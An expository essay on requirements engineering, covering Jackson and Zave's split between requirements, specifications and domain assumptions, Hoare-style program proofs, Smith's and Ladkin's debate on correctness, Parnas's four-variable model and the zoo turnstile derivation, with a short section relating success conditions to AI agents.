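# Requirements, specifications and the gap between the world and the machine, from program correctness to AI agents

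## What a requirement, a specification and a domain assumption are

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what customers and users want from a computer system, writing it down, and working out what the software must do to bring it about. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, who developed it together in the 1990s. They distinguished three kinds of statement that engineers often confused. A requirement is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world. A specification is a condition on a machine's behaviour at the points where it touches the world. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that the engineers take to be true whatever the machine does. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if the domain assumptions hold, so a machine can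 meet its specification and still not give its owners what they wanted.

People also use the word "requirement" more loosely. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) lists seven sentences that people in the trade would call requirements, including a limit on the computer's weight, a delivery date and an order to write the programs in Ada. Jackson accepts at most three of them as requirements, and more probably two: that the system must produce a monthly report of outstanding debts, and that a lift's doors should begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the button at a floor. Both concern something that happens in the world once the machine is running.

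### Machine and environment

Here, the machine is a general-purpose computer together with the software that adapts it to one job. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, prefer "machine" to "system" because engineers sometimes use "system" for just the computer and its programs, and sometimes include the users and everything around them. The environment is the part of the world in which people will observe and judge the machine's effects. For a program that controls a lift, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The boundary between machine and environment depends on the job. For someone writing an operating system's kernel (its innermost part), the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

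The machine and its environment interact only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When the lift's computer switches on the motor, the same event takes place in the computer and in the motor's switch. A passenger who gives up waiting and walks off causes an event in the environment only. Each shared event is controlled by one side, the side that can start it. The computer controls the motor switch, and the environment controls the sensor at each floor, which changes state when the lift car moves.

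### The patient monitor

*A reference model for requirements and specifications*, which Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave published in 2000 and which Zave describes as a condensation of the earlier work, has an example small enough to take apart completely. A hospital wants a nurse to know when a patient's heart stops. The engineers have a computer, a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest, and a buzzer that the computer can switch on. They write down four statements:

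- Requirement: whenever the patient's heart stops, a nurse receives a warning.
- Specification: whenever the sound at the sensor falls below a set threshold, the buzzer sounds.
- Domain assumption about the heart: when it stops, the sound from the chest falls below that threshold.
- Domain assumption about the nurse: there is always one near enough to hear the buzzer.

The requirement is about a heart and a nurse, but the machine has contact with neither. The machine and the ward share only the sound level at the sensor, which the environment controls, and the buzzer, which the machine controls. The engineers therefore cannot give a programmer the requirement alone, because a program can compare a sensor reading with another number but has no access to the heart.

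The assumption about the heart implies that if the heart stops, the sound falls below the threshold. A machine that meets its specification then sounds the buzzer. The assumption about the nurse implies that a nurse is near enough to hear it and so receives the warning, which meets the requirement. Only the buzzer step depends on the machine, and the other steps depend on facts about the ward. Reasoning from assumptions and a specification to a requirement is called a satisfaction argument.

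Suppose the nurse has gone to the pharmacy on another floor. When the patient's heart stops, the sound falls and the buzzer goes off, but nobody comes because the nurse is too far away to hear it. The monitor has no fault. The assumption about the heart can fail as well. If a pump beside the bed is loud enough to keep the reading above the threshold, the buzzer stays silent while the patient dies, and the monitor still meets its specification. More testing of the software would expose neither failure.

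In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde separates assumptions that describe how things are from those that prescribe how people should behave, although the machine cannot make them do it. He calls the prescriptive ones expectations. The assumption that a stopped heart goes quiet is descriptive, so the hospital can only find out whether it is true. The assumption that a nurse stays within earshot is an expectation, and the hospital can make it more likely to hold, for instance by writing a rota and a rule about who covers for whom.

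The same specification can also satisfy a requirement in one building and fail to in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, takes a door that should admit only authorised people. The computer cannot sense whether someone is authorised, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone types a valid password. Meeting the requirement then depends on the assumptions that authorised people have passwords, remember them and keep them to themselves. These may hold well enough in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember their own, the same program lets the wrong people through while still meeting its specification.

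### Wishes and facts

Jackson and Zave used the names of two grammatical moods to distinguish what engineers want from what they rely on. Optative statements express wishes, and indicative statements express "what is the case whether we wish it or not". Domain assumptions are indicative, while requirements and specifications are optative because they describe what will be true only if the machine makes it so.

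The wording of a statement does not show its mood. "A nurse hears the buzzer" could be something the hospital hopes to achieve or something it is counting on. Jackson and Zave add that a requirement changes mood once a working machine is in place, because it then describes the way things are. For these reasons they keep the two kinds of statement in separate descriptions and label each description as one or the other, instead of relying on the word "shall" in each sentence.

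The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that follows Zave and Jackson's paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), defines an indicative statement as one that describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". The words "in spite of" matter most, because an indicative statement must also hold after the machine arrives. Jackson says explicitly that the assumptions have to describe the environment with the machine installed and running, and that installing a machine often changes the environment, especially human habits. For example, a ward that buys monitors may well decide that one nurse can now look after two corridors. The assumption about the nurse, true when someone checked it, would then be false, partly because of the monitor.

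### The formula

In words, the relation between the three kinds of statement is this: if the environment is as the domain assumptions describe it, and the machine behaves as its specification demands, then the requirement holds. With K for the domain assumptions (K for knowledge, since many authors call them domain knowledge), S for the specification and R for the requirement, the same thing in symbols is

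K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ comes from logic and means that one can derive the right side from the left side. The letters vary from paper to paper. Jackson writes E, for environment, instead of K, and the reference model of 2000 uses W, for world.

Jackson insists that engineers derive R from K and S rather than just claim that K and S together imply it. The bare claim would be one more statement about the hospital, and it might be false. A derivation adds no such statement, because everything it uses about the environment must already be in K, where somebody can look at it and ask whether it is true. Applied strictly, this rule exposes a gap in the argument for the monitor. A nurse near enough to hear a buzzer may not notice it or understand it as a warning about this patient. If "receives a warning" means that the nurse has understood it, K needs another statement about how nurses respond to buzzers,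 and that statement is open to doubt on a ward where buzzers sound all day.

A specification also has to stay within the shared phenomena and meet some further conditions, which Zave and Jackson set out formally, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about the ward. Van Lamsweerde describes the same division as one of vocabulary, with requirements in the words of the people who have the problem and specifications in the words of the developers. In his example, the requirement is that a car's handbrake releases itself when the motor is physically revving up. The specification is that a variable for the handbrake takes the value "off" when a variable for the motor has the value "up". The two statements are equivalent only as long as the variables match the state of the car.

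### Verification, validation and what a program can check

Verification, in its narrow sense, checks whether the machine meets its specification. Validation checks whether the written specification and assumptions match what people want and what is true of the world. Easterbrook also counts the step from K and S to R as verification, and arrives at four questions. For the patient monitor, they are as follows.

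| Question | Easterbrook's term | Could a program answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this computer sound the buzzer whenever the reading falls below the threshold? | Verification | Yes, if the specification is precise |
| Do the specification and the assumptions together yield the warning? | Verification | In principle, if someone has written R and K precisely enough; in practice people do it by hand, if they do it at all |
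| Has the hospital stated everything it wants? | Validation | No |
| Are the assumptions about hearts and nurses true, and are any missing? | Validation | No |

The question of what the hospital wants matters because the requirement, as worded, doesn't forbid false alarms. The buzzer could also go off whenever the patient rolled onto the sensor without violating the requirement or the specification, and the nurses would soon learn to ignore it. Checking the program against the specification would not reveal this problem, because nobody wrote down a rule against false alarms.

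Easterbrook holds that validation is inherently subjective, since two people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the requirements are. This seems a little strong for domain assumptions. Someone can stand at the far end of the corridor and listen for the buzzer, and two honest observers will usually agree on whether it can be heard. But the argument for the monitor depends on a nurse always being within earshot, and a finite number of trials cannot show that.

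A condition is machine-checkable when a program can decide whether it holds from the information that reaches the program. Jackson explains why such conditions are mostly found at the boundary between the machine and the world. People may argue about whether one car hit another, but there is no doubt whether someone hit a particular key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to remove the doubt. Most of the world was not designed this way. Words like "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even a clear word has borderline cases.

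His warehouse example shows that a checkable condition can be close to the real one without being the same. A program records every delivery and every issue of widgets, and from these it can compute the expected stock exactly. The actual stock is the number of widgets on the shelves. The claim that the two are equal rests on an assumption about the warehouse, that nobody steals widgets and none appear from nowhere, and the program's arithmetic gives no evidence for it.

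### Instructions and success conditions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a booking service or a command line, and reading their results. The machine here is the model, its tools and the program that runs them. A success condition is the test a program uses to determine whether the agent has finished its task. In the coding agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the user can set a condition, for example that all the code calling a new interface compiles and the tests pass, and a model checks after each turn whether it holds.

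A person's instruction to an agent looks like a requirement because it usually names a result in the world. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) applies Jackson's formula to software that agents operate, and gives "schedule this meeting" as a typical request. The user wants certain people to meet at a certain time and probably hasn't thought about calendar records. Such instructions also rely on domain assumptions, most of them unstated. "Cancel my reservation" presupposes that there is exactly one reservation to cancel, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) analyses such requests as relying on claims that the user either states or presupposes.

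A success condition looks like a specification because the program that applies it can use only what reaches the machine, such as files, test results and replies from tools. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) openly accept that limit. Software enforces the requirements that it can reliably execute or verify while the agent works, and the ambiguous or subjective ones remain advisory or are left out of enforcement.

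Some checks cover more of the world than others. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026), which writes the formula as S, K ⊢ R, warns against agents that take a successful call to another program as proof that anything changed. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for tests of agents. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists. Checking for the reservation is a much better test than relying on what the agent says, but the traveller wanted to be in another city, and a reservation gets them there only if the airline honours it and the name on it matches the passport.

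Success conditions are only partly like specifications. A specification constrains what the machine does for as long as it runs, but many success conditions cover only the state of things when the agent stops, so an agent can meet them in a way the user would never have allowed.

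## Before 1995: programs proved correct against specifications that no one could prove

Computer scientists worked with conditions on how things stand when a program stops long before there were AI agents. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), built a method of proving programs correct out of them. C. A. R. Hoare, then at the Queen's University of Belfast, wrote

P {Q} R

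for the claim that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Hoare's R is a statement about the values of the program's variables, so it is not a requirement in Jackson and Zave's sense, although the letter is the same.

### What a program proof establishes

Hoare's example divides a whole number x by a whole number y through repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. If x is 17 and y is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, q rises to 3, and the program stops because 5 is larger than 2. There is no precondition. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y.

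The proof begins with the equation, which holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each round of the loop lowers r by y and raises y × q by the same amount, so the equation still holds after any number of rounds. The loop ends only when r is less than y, which is the other half of the postcondition. The proof doesn't require running the program, and it covers pairs of numbers that no tester would think of trying.

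Hoare called this postcondition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If y is 0, subtracting it never lowers r, so the program never stops, but the claim P {Q} R still holds because it covers only runs that finish. The postcondition also doesn't require x and y to keep their original values. A program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 therefore satisfies the postcondition for every input without dividing anything, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is less than 1.

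Hoare was careful to state what a proof assumes about the computer. When a sum exceeds the largest integer a computer can represent, the program may never complete the operation, the result may stay at the largest value, or the count may start again from 0, depending on the computer's design. His basic axioms hold under all three designs, and a proof that relies on a particular design has to list that design's behavior as an axiom. Anyone who moves the program to another computer can then see where the proof depended on the old one.

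Hoare gave no comparable method for checking that a specification captures what a program's users want. He wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its users' intentions, and that his technique applies if those intentions can be described rigorously as statements about the values of variables. For example, in a program that monitors patients, someone must first represent a stopped heart as the value of a variable, and no step of the proof checks that value against the patient. The proof can therefore be valid even if the postcondition is wrong.

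Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more emphatic about where the programmer's job begins. He argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that a program by itself is "no more than half a conjecture". The other half is the functional specification, and the programmer's task is to present the two together as a proven theorem. He wanted first-year students to learn programming in a language that nobody had implemented on campus, so that they could not be tempted to test anything. Students in such a course start from a specification that is already formal, though Dijkstra knew that someone had to write it. According to the blogger egdaylight, he later called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification "the Pleasantness Problem", and took it less seriously than the step from specification to program.

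### Smith's argument

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who conferred about the alarm thought an attack very unlikely because tensions were not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with this case, taken from a book that relied on newspaper reports of December 1960. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

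He argued that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. No one can design a system to deal with the world in all its detail, so designers first choose a model that includes some features of the world and omits the rest. The model behind a set of traffic lights, for example, may include only vehicles with enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, which leaves out many bicycles. The designers then write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but it doesn't compare the model with the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the specification and the program, and the program can still be proved correct.

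Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and speak of relative consistency. Model theory, a branch of logic, deals with how descriptions relate to models, but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation did not solve this, because people build simulations from models too. Much later, Nancy Leveson repeated the main point in a column on software safety that egdaylight quotes, writing that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

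Thule was not the only false alarm. Borning (1987) reports that the North American warning system mistakenly indicated Soviet missiles on several occasions. In one case that Smith describes, an operator had mounted a training tape simulating a full-scale attack on a computer that happened to take over when the main one had problems. Every program involved may have met its specification, but the assumption that the incoming data described what was in the sky was false.

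Another of Smith's examples doesn't involve the outside world. A specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and gives it 14. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, but −1 and −14 would still meet the specification. Whoever wrote the specification left out part of what they wanted, whereas the designers at Thule, as far as one can tell from Smith's account, had a clear enough goal but overlooked a fact about what reflects radar.

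Jackson and Zave's vocabulary separates these two faults more clearly than Smith's talk of models and intentions. The factoring program has an incomplete requirement. The warning system relied on a false domain assumption, roughly that anything returning this kind of echo is a missile. A moderately imaginative reader who saw that assumption written out on its own might think of the moon as a counterexample, although Smith is surely right that nothing guarantees it.

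He also explains why the list of such sentences never ends. Suppose a company's contract for refrigerators requires the inside to stay between 3 and 6 degrees and sets limits on power and cost. A plastic bag that kept food at 4 degrees would qualify, and so would a refrigerator that flung out projectiles when someone opened the door. Ruling these out takes more clauses, and a buyer relies on hundreds of properties without mentioning them. The clauses can also be too strict. If a customer puts a running toaster inside or pulls out the plug, the temperature will go out of range, but everyone would blame the customer. The temperature clause makes sense only with assumptions about how people use refrigerators, and Smith doubts that anyone can state them all.

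### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) answered Smith from the verifiers' side. Ladkin, who had analysed a technical description of the Airbus A320's braking system, conceded that a proof about a program does not guarantee that the program does what people intend, and wrote that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. He called requirements "the logical weak point", but denied that the weakness affects every system.

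Smith's conclusion applies to all programs only if every system rests on a model in a strong sense, a stand-in that resembles the real thing in some respects and differs from it in others, like a tenth-scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel. Ladkin argues that the number five is not that kind of model of a bowl of five oranges, because someone who counts the oranges ignores their colour and taste but still reports something exactly true. If the requirement is itself mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, engineers can establish that they have stated it correctly, and a proof then covers everything down to the hardware.

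He adds an argument from the philosophy of perception. John Locke, on a common reading, held that people perceive only their ideas of things. George Berkeley objected that they could then never know whether their ideas resembled the things. In the same way, designers who could reach the world only through models could never judge whether a model fitted. Designers evidently can judge this, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the world itself, and in some cases they could describe it directly.

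This is a decent argument against the view that nobody can state anything exactly about the world, but it doesn't help much with Thule, where the designers knew about the moon as well as anyone and failed to think of it. Ladkin does not claim otherwise. He puts the missile-warning system among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. The class of exceptions also looks small, since even Smith's factoring program, which is pure mathematics, had a wrong specification.

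Ladkin's remarks about people are more useful for what came later. Smith thought that engineers could formally specify hardly anything about human behaviour and would be pushed into describing only what happens inside the machine. Ladkin proposed stating instead that if the operator meets the operator's own specification, then the system and its environment satisfy certain conditions. This conditional can be as rigorous as any other statement, though he admitted that ensuring the operator meets the specification is trickier. It has much the same form as K, S ⊢ R, with the operator's duties among the domain assumptions. He treated hardware similarly, by weakening the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the condition holds". He knew of no similar way to handle a mistaken requirement.

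### Describing the world as well as the program

Jackson had approached the gap from the world's side some years before Smith's paper. In a paper for the 1978 International Conference on Software Engineering, as van Lamsweerde recounts, he pointed out that the entities and events engineers consider when working out requirements belong to the real world around the software. Van Lamsweerde recalls that confusion on this point persisted, and that it was often unclear whether engineers' diagrams and specification languages described objects in the software or their counterparts outside it.

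A box marked "member" in a diagram for a library could stand for a record or a person. If it stands for a record, a program can enforce the rule that a member has at most six books by refusing to add a seventh entry. If it stands for a person, that refusal doesn't ensure the rule holds, because the person may have taken a seventh book without checking it out. In Jackson's view, the box stands for the person, and the record is a separate thing, like the computed stock in his warehouse example.

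David Parnas and colleagues, working independently of Jackson, gave the gap a mathematical form around 1990. Their four-variable model describes a control system by four groups of quantities that change over time. Monitored variables are the quantities in the environment to which the system should respond, and controlled variables are the ones it should affect. Input variables are what the software reads from its devices, and output variables are what it sends to them. Five relations connect the groups. For a refrigerator they might look like this:

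| Relation | Connects | Subject | Refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | Monitored and controlled | What nature allows, whatever the software does | With the compressor off, the air warms by at most half a degree a minute |
| REQ | Monitored and controlled | What people want | The compressor runs when the air is above 6 degrees and is off below 3; in between, either will do |
| IN | Monitored and input | How the sensors behave | The reading is within 1 degree of the air temperature |
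| OUT | Output and controlled | How the output devices behave | The compressor runs exactly when the output is 1 |
| SOF | Input and output | What the software does | The output is 1 when the reading is 5 or more, and otherwise 0 |

With m, c, i and o for the monitored, controlled, input and output values, the software is acceptable if, for all such values,

NAT(m, c), IN(m, i), SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) together imply REQ(m, c),

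a condition in which later authors found a flaw. In the example, air above 6 degrees gives a reading above 5, the output is 1, and the compressor runs. Air below 3 degrees gives a reading below 4, and the compressor is off. NAT does no work here. It would if the software took a reading only every few minutes, because the engineers would then need to know how far the air could warm in the meantime.

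Each of these is a relation, so one temperature can go with several readings, and engineers can write down how inaccurate a sensor is. They can then discover that no program would be good enough, which proofs about the program's own variables would never reveal. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. A reading of 4 could come from air at 2 degrees, when the compressor must be off, or from air at 7 degrees, when it must run. A program that decides from the current reading alone will get one of these cases wrong, so the engineers need a better sensor or a less demanding requirement.

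In Jackson and Zave's terms, SOF is the specification, REQ is the requirement, and NAT, IN and OUT are domain assumptions, with the machine reduced to the software. The model turns part of what Smith said had no theory into sentences that someone can test, in this case with a good thermometer. It doesn't help designers choose what to monitor. If the designers at Thule had picked "missiles in flight" as their monitored variable, the moon could have appeared in their description only as an unexplained radar error. The model also has no obvious place for facts about things that are neither monitored nor controlled, such as how fast milk goes sour at 6 degrees, even if the milk is the reason someone bought the refrigerator.

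### Getting from the requirement to the specification

The five relations record a design, but an engineer who has only REQ still has to find a suitable SOF. W. Lewis Johnson addressed that step in a 1988 paper, also titled *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. Jackson and Zave consider it in many ways the closest to their own in philosophy, and name two of its transformations. The first, "removing the perfect knowledge assumption", is needed because people tend to state requirements as if the machine could know anything relevant, such as that a heart has stopped. The engineer restates the requirement in terms of something the machine can detect, such as the sound level at a sensor. The second, defining capabilities, handles requirements for things the machine cannot bring about. For example, a monitor cannot make a nurse aware of a warning, but it can sound a buzzer.

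Jackson and Zave describe Johnson as editing a requirement until it became a specification. They instead keep the two as separate statements linked by domain assumptions, an approach they consider more general because it also covers the reuse of existing specifications. For example, when a hospital buys a monitor off the shelf, nobody has derived the monitor's specification from the hospital's requirement, but one can still ask whether the specification and the facts about the ward together yield the warning. Jackson and Zave also claim to explain more exactly than Johnson when a capability is missing and what fills the gap, which is a true statement about the environment that connects something the machine controls with the thing the engineers want to affect.

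Jack Mostow had met the same obstacles in artificial intelligence, in a 1983 paper on a problem-solver that makes advice operational by turning it into something a program can carry out. Advice to a card player to avoid taking points, for example, is no use to a program that cannot tell which card will take them. Two of Mostow's goals were that a condition be evaluable and that it be achievable, and Jackson and Zave match these roughly to Johnson's two transformations. Their reservation was that Mostow's approach, which was meant for automated problem-solving, would assume that the environment is as malleable as the machine if applied to requirements. A problem-solver can look for any change that makes its goal easier to reach, whereas an engineer who fits a monitor to a ward has to accept how hearts behave.

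In 1991, Martin Feather, Stephen Fickas and Robert Helm took a position between the two. They designed the environment along with the machine, and divided responsibility for a goal among people, devices and programs. In one technique, which they called brinkmanship, they identified the actions that could violate a constraint, added components to control those actions, and made some agent responsible for them. In another, one agent obtained missing information and passed it on. Jackson and Zave accept designing the environment as a legitimate way to do requirements engineering, but emphasise a fixed environment to which the machine must adapt. They also find that brinkmanship covers requirements that something must never happen, but not requirements that something must eventually happen.

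## 1995: Jackson and Zave derive a specification for a zoo turnstile

At the entrance to a zoo, nobody should get in without paying, and anyone who pays should be able to get in. The first requirement concerns something that must never happen, and the second something that must happen. Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* works through both with a single set of domain assumptions. Zave has since singled it out as a complete example of their approach, unlike the many small fragments in their 1997 paper. The 2005 programme of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) lists it as the most influential paper from the 1995 meeting, with a talk by Jackson and Zave called "Where Can You Go When You're Through the Turnstile?"

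The turnstile has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical connection to a small computer. A visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position. From there it keeps turning by itself, nudges the visitor into the zoo and returns to its starting position. A lock can stop the barrier from reaching the halfway position. The zoo has already chosen this apparatus, so only the software remains to be written. The machine is the computer with that software, and the environment is the turnstile and the people who use it.

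### Five events

Before stating any requirement, Jackson and Zave decide which events to describe. For each event they write a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal description that lets someone at the turnstile recognise it.

| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position | Yes | Environment |
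| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gets into the zoo | No | Environment |
| Coin | A valid coin goes into the slot | Yes | Environment |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |

The computer receives no signal when a visitor enters, although the zoo cares about entries. The turnstile must also send different signals for a push and a coin, or the computer could not tell which had happened. Jackson and Zave ignore the time a signal takes to travel. If the delay mattered, they would count the cable as part of the environment, and the machine would share only the events at its own end of the cable.

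The computer can block Push by locking the barrier, but visitors control the event because only they can cause it. They also control Coin, which the computer can neither cause nor prevent. Control is never shared, so if either side could start an event, engineers should treat it as two events. For example, if a keeper could also lock the barrier with a key, locking by key and locking by signal would need separate designations. Jackson and Zave thought jointly controlled events were unrealistic, and criticised an earlier scheme by Eric Dubois for relying on them.

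The informal half of a designation takes some care to write. Jackson illustrated this in 1997 with the word "mother". "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers count, "natural mother" is unclear in cases of surrogacy, and "genetic mother" works until someone combines the genes of two women in one child. He thought the description only had to be good enough for the world in which the system will run, so "b is a bird" may do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

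A careful designation also makes it possible to show that an assumption is false. Jackson argued that readers who are unsure what a term refers to will adjust its meaning until the sentence is true, and so will rarely challenge it. The assumption that pushes and entries alternate is an example. Suppose a visitor leans on the barrier and steps back, and the next visitor pushes through. A reader with a vague idea of pushing could count two pushes and one entry, or decide that leaning doesn't count. Under the designation, the first visitor's lean isn't a push because the barrier didn't reach halfway. If the barrier had reached halfway twice with no entry in between, the assumption would be false.

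### Turnstiles, visitors or profit

Engineers often say that requirements are relative, since one person's requirement is another person's implementation. The zoo might want to control a turnstile, to admit and exclude visitors, or to make a profit. If it wants profit, the developers might reasonably recommend free entry, or advise the owners to sell the zoo and redevelop the land. Jackson and Zave raise these possibilities and use the designations to choose among them. Their five events include no prices, running costs or land values, so nobody can state a requirement about profit in these terms. Someone still has to decide that this is the right problem, but the designations put that decision in writing, so the zoo can object to it.

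Broader terms admit other solutions. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, imagine a city that wants to charge a dollar for entry to its parks. Their requirements mention only people, paying and the park. A fence with a coin-operated barrier would meet them, and so would a fence with ticket collectors, or armed guards who shoot anyone who hasn't paid. (The slides drop the guards on the grounds that they would have to shoot only the right people.)

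Godfrey and colleagues warn that requirements that mention the parts of one solution make that solution compulsory. By this standard, the zoo's requirements already contain some design, because Coin and Enter refer to a slot and a barrier. But the zoo chose its turnstile before it hired anyone to write the software, so the programmers take the turnstile as given, just as they do the visitors. A consultant asked to rethink the zoo's entrance would need different designations.

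### Why the payment requirement is not a specification

To state the payment requirement formally, let the name of each event stand for the number of times it has happened so far. At every moment,

Enter ≤ Coin

The zoo does not require payments and entries to alternate, because that would inconvenience a teacher who wants to pay for a whole school party at once.

Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must obey, at the least, before it can serve as a specification:

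- It mentions only phenomena of the environment that the machine shares.
- It constrains only events that the machine controls, so that a programmer can make them happen or hold them back without reasoning about the environment.
- It describes the conditions for acting in terms of what has already happened, and never in terms of what happens afterwards.

The requirement Enter ≤ Coin breaks all of them. Enter is not an event the machine shares with its environment. To keep the inequality true, the machine would have to make people pay or stop them from entering, but it controls neither Coin nor Enter. The inequality also covers every future moment, so whether the machine could unlock the barrier would depend on whether the people who then come through will outnumber the coins.

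Rewording helps only if the environment has suitable properties. Jackson describes a lift owner who wants a request for a floor cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell passengers apart, so no program could do this without different equipment. The zoo is better off because the turnstile lets the machine act on something that happens just before each entry.

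### Replacing entries with pushes

The assumption that Push and Enter alternate, starting with Push, means that nobody can enter without pushing and that the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered. The number of entries is therefore always equal to the number of pushes or one less:

Push − 1 ≤ Enter ≤ Push

If the machine can ensure Push ≤ Coin, then Enter ≤ Push ≤ Coin, and the payment requirement holds. The new condition involves only shared events.

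It is also stricter than the zoo's requirement. A visitor could push the barrier halfway and drop her coin into the slot while it carried her round. She would have paid by the time she was inside, so Enter ≤ Coin would be true throughout. But for a moment there would have been one push and no coin, which the stronger condition forbids. Jackson and Zave call this strengthening inevitable. After the push, the barrier will carry her into the zoo whatever the machine does, and the machine cannot make her pay. It can prevent an unpaid entry only by preventing the push, so the coin must come first.

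The strengthening is necessary only because of this turnstile's design. If the barrier had a brake that worked in the second half of its turn, the machine could let people push first and hold them until they paid. The weaker condition would then be enough, though a visitor without coins would be stuck in the barrier.

Push ≤ Coin is still not a specification, because visitors control Push and the inequality applies to future events as well as past ones. The machine can, however, count the pushes and coins so far. When the counts are equal, one more push would break the condition, so the machine must prevent a push until another coin drops. It can do this by locking the barrier, since Jackson and Zave assume that nobody can push a locked barrier to the halfway position.

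They word this assumption cautiously because they do not know what the mechanism would do with two locking signals in a row. It might ignore the second signal or break. They assume only that, as long as the signals alternate and begin with Unlock, no push can happen before the first Unlock or between a Lock and the next Unlock. They therefore define "locked" by the signals sent so far, without observing the bolt. The assumption contains the claim about the physical barrier, which someone can test by trying to push.

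### The specification and its timing

An engineer has to narrow the admission requirement before deriving anything from it. Read literally, it means that nothing should keep out a visitor who has paid. No machine can guarantee that, because other people in the queue, a police cordon or her own reluctance to push could stop her. Jackson and Zave take the requirement to mean that the machine will not prevent her from entering, so the barrier should be unlocked whenever there have been fewer pushes than coins.

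The specification tells the machine to alternate its signals, starting with Unlock, and to follow these rules:

| | Push = Coin (nobody has a push in credit) | Push < Coin (someone does) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier locked | Do not unlock | Unlock in less than 250 ms |
| Barrier unlocked | Lock in less than 760 ms, unless a coin drops first | Do not lock |

The left column comes from the payment requirement and the right column from the admission requirement. The limit of 760 ms depends on one more domain assumption. Jackson and Zave state that hydraulic damping in the turnstile ensures at least 750 ms between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 ms before the next push. Successive pushes are therefore at least 760 ms apart, so a machine that responds in less time will lock the barrier before the next visitor can push. The 250 ms limit is instead a judgement about how long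 someone who has paid should have to wait.

Suppose a teacher pays for two children:

| Time (ms) | Event | Coin | Push | Enter | What the machine must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unlock before 250 |
| 100 | Unlock | 1 | 0 | 0 | Stay unlocked |
| 900 | Coin | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stay unlocked |
| 2,000 | Push | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stay unlocked |
| 2,800 | Enter | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stay unlocked |
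| 2,900 | Push | 2 | 2 | 1 | Lock before 3,660, unless a coin drops |
| 3,500 | Lock | 2 | 2 | 1 | Stay locked until a coin drops |
| 3,700 | Enter | 2 | 2 | 2 | Stay locked until a coin drops |

The machine could have locked the barrier at 2,901 ms, but Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits, because the next person in the queue may pay in the meantime and make the lock unnecessary. Waiting of this kind is very awkward to specify under the assumption, common among researchers, that a machine reacts to each event before the next one occurs. That assumption keeps time out of the specification altogether.

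The hardware determines how much of this is needed. One barrier that Godfrey and colleagues describe allows one turn per unlocking signal and then locks itself. With that barrier, the machine would never have to lock the turnstile quickly, and the argument would not need the facts about damping.

The argument that the zoo's barrier enforces payment starts by supposing that a push takes the number of pushes above the number of coins for the first time. Just before that push, the two numbers were equal and the barrier was unlocked, since nobody can push a locked one. The specification forbids the machine from unlocking the barrier while the numbers are equal. A coin cannot have made them equal, because pushes would then have outnumbered coins before it dropped. They must have become equal through an earlier push, at least 760 ms before, and no coin has dropped since. The machine therefore had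 to lock the barrier less than 760 ms after that earlier push, so the extra push could not have happened.

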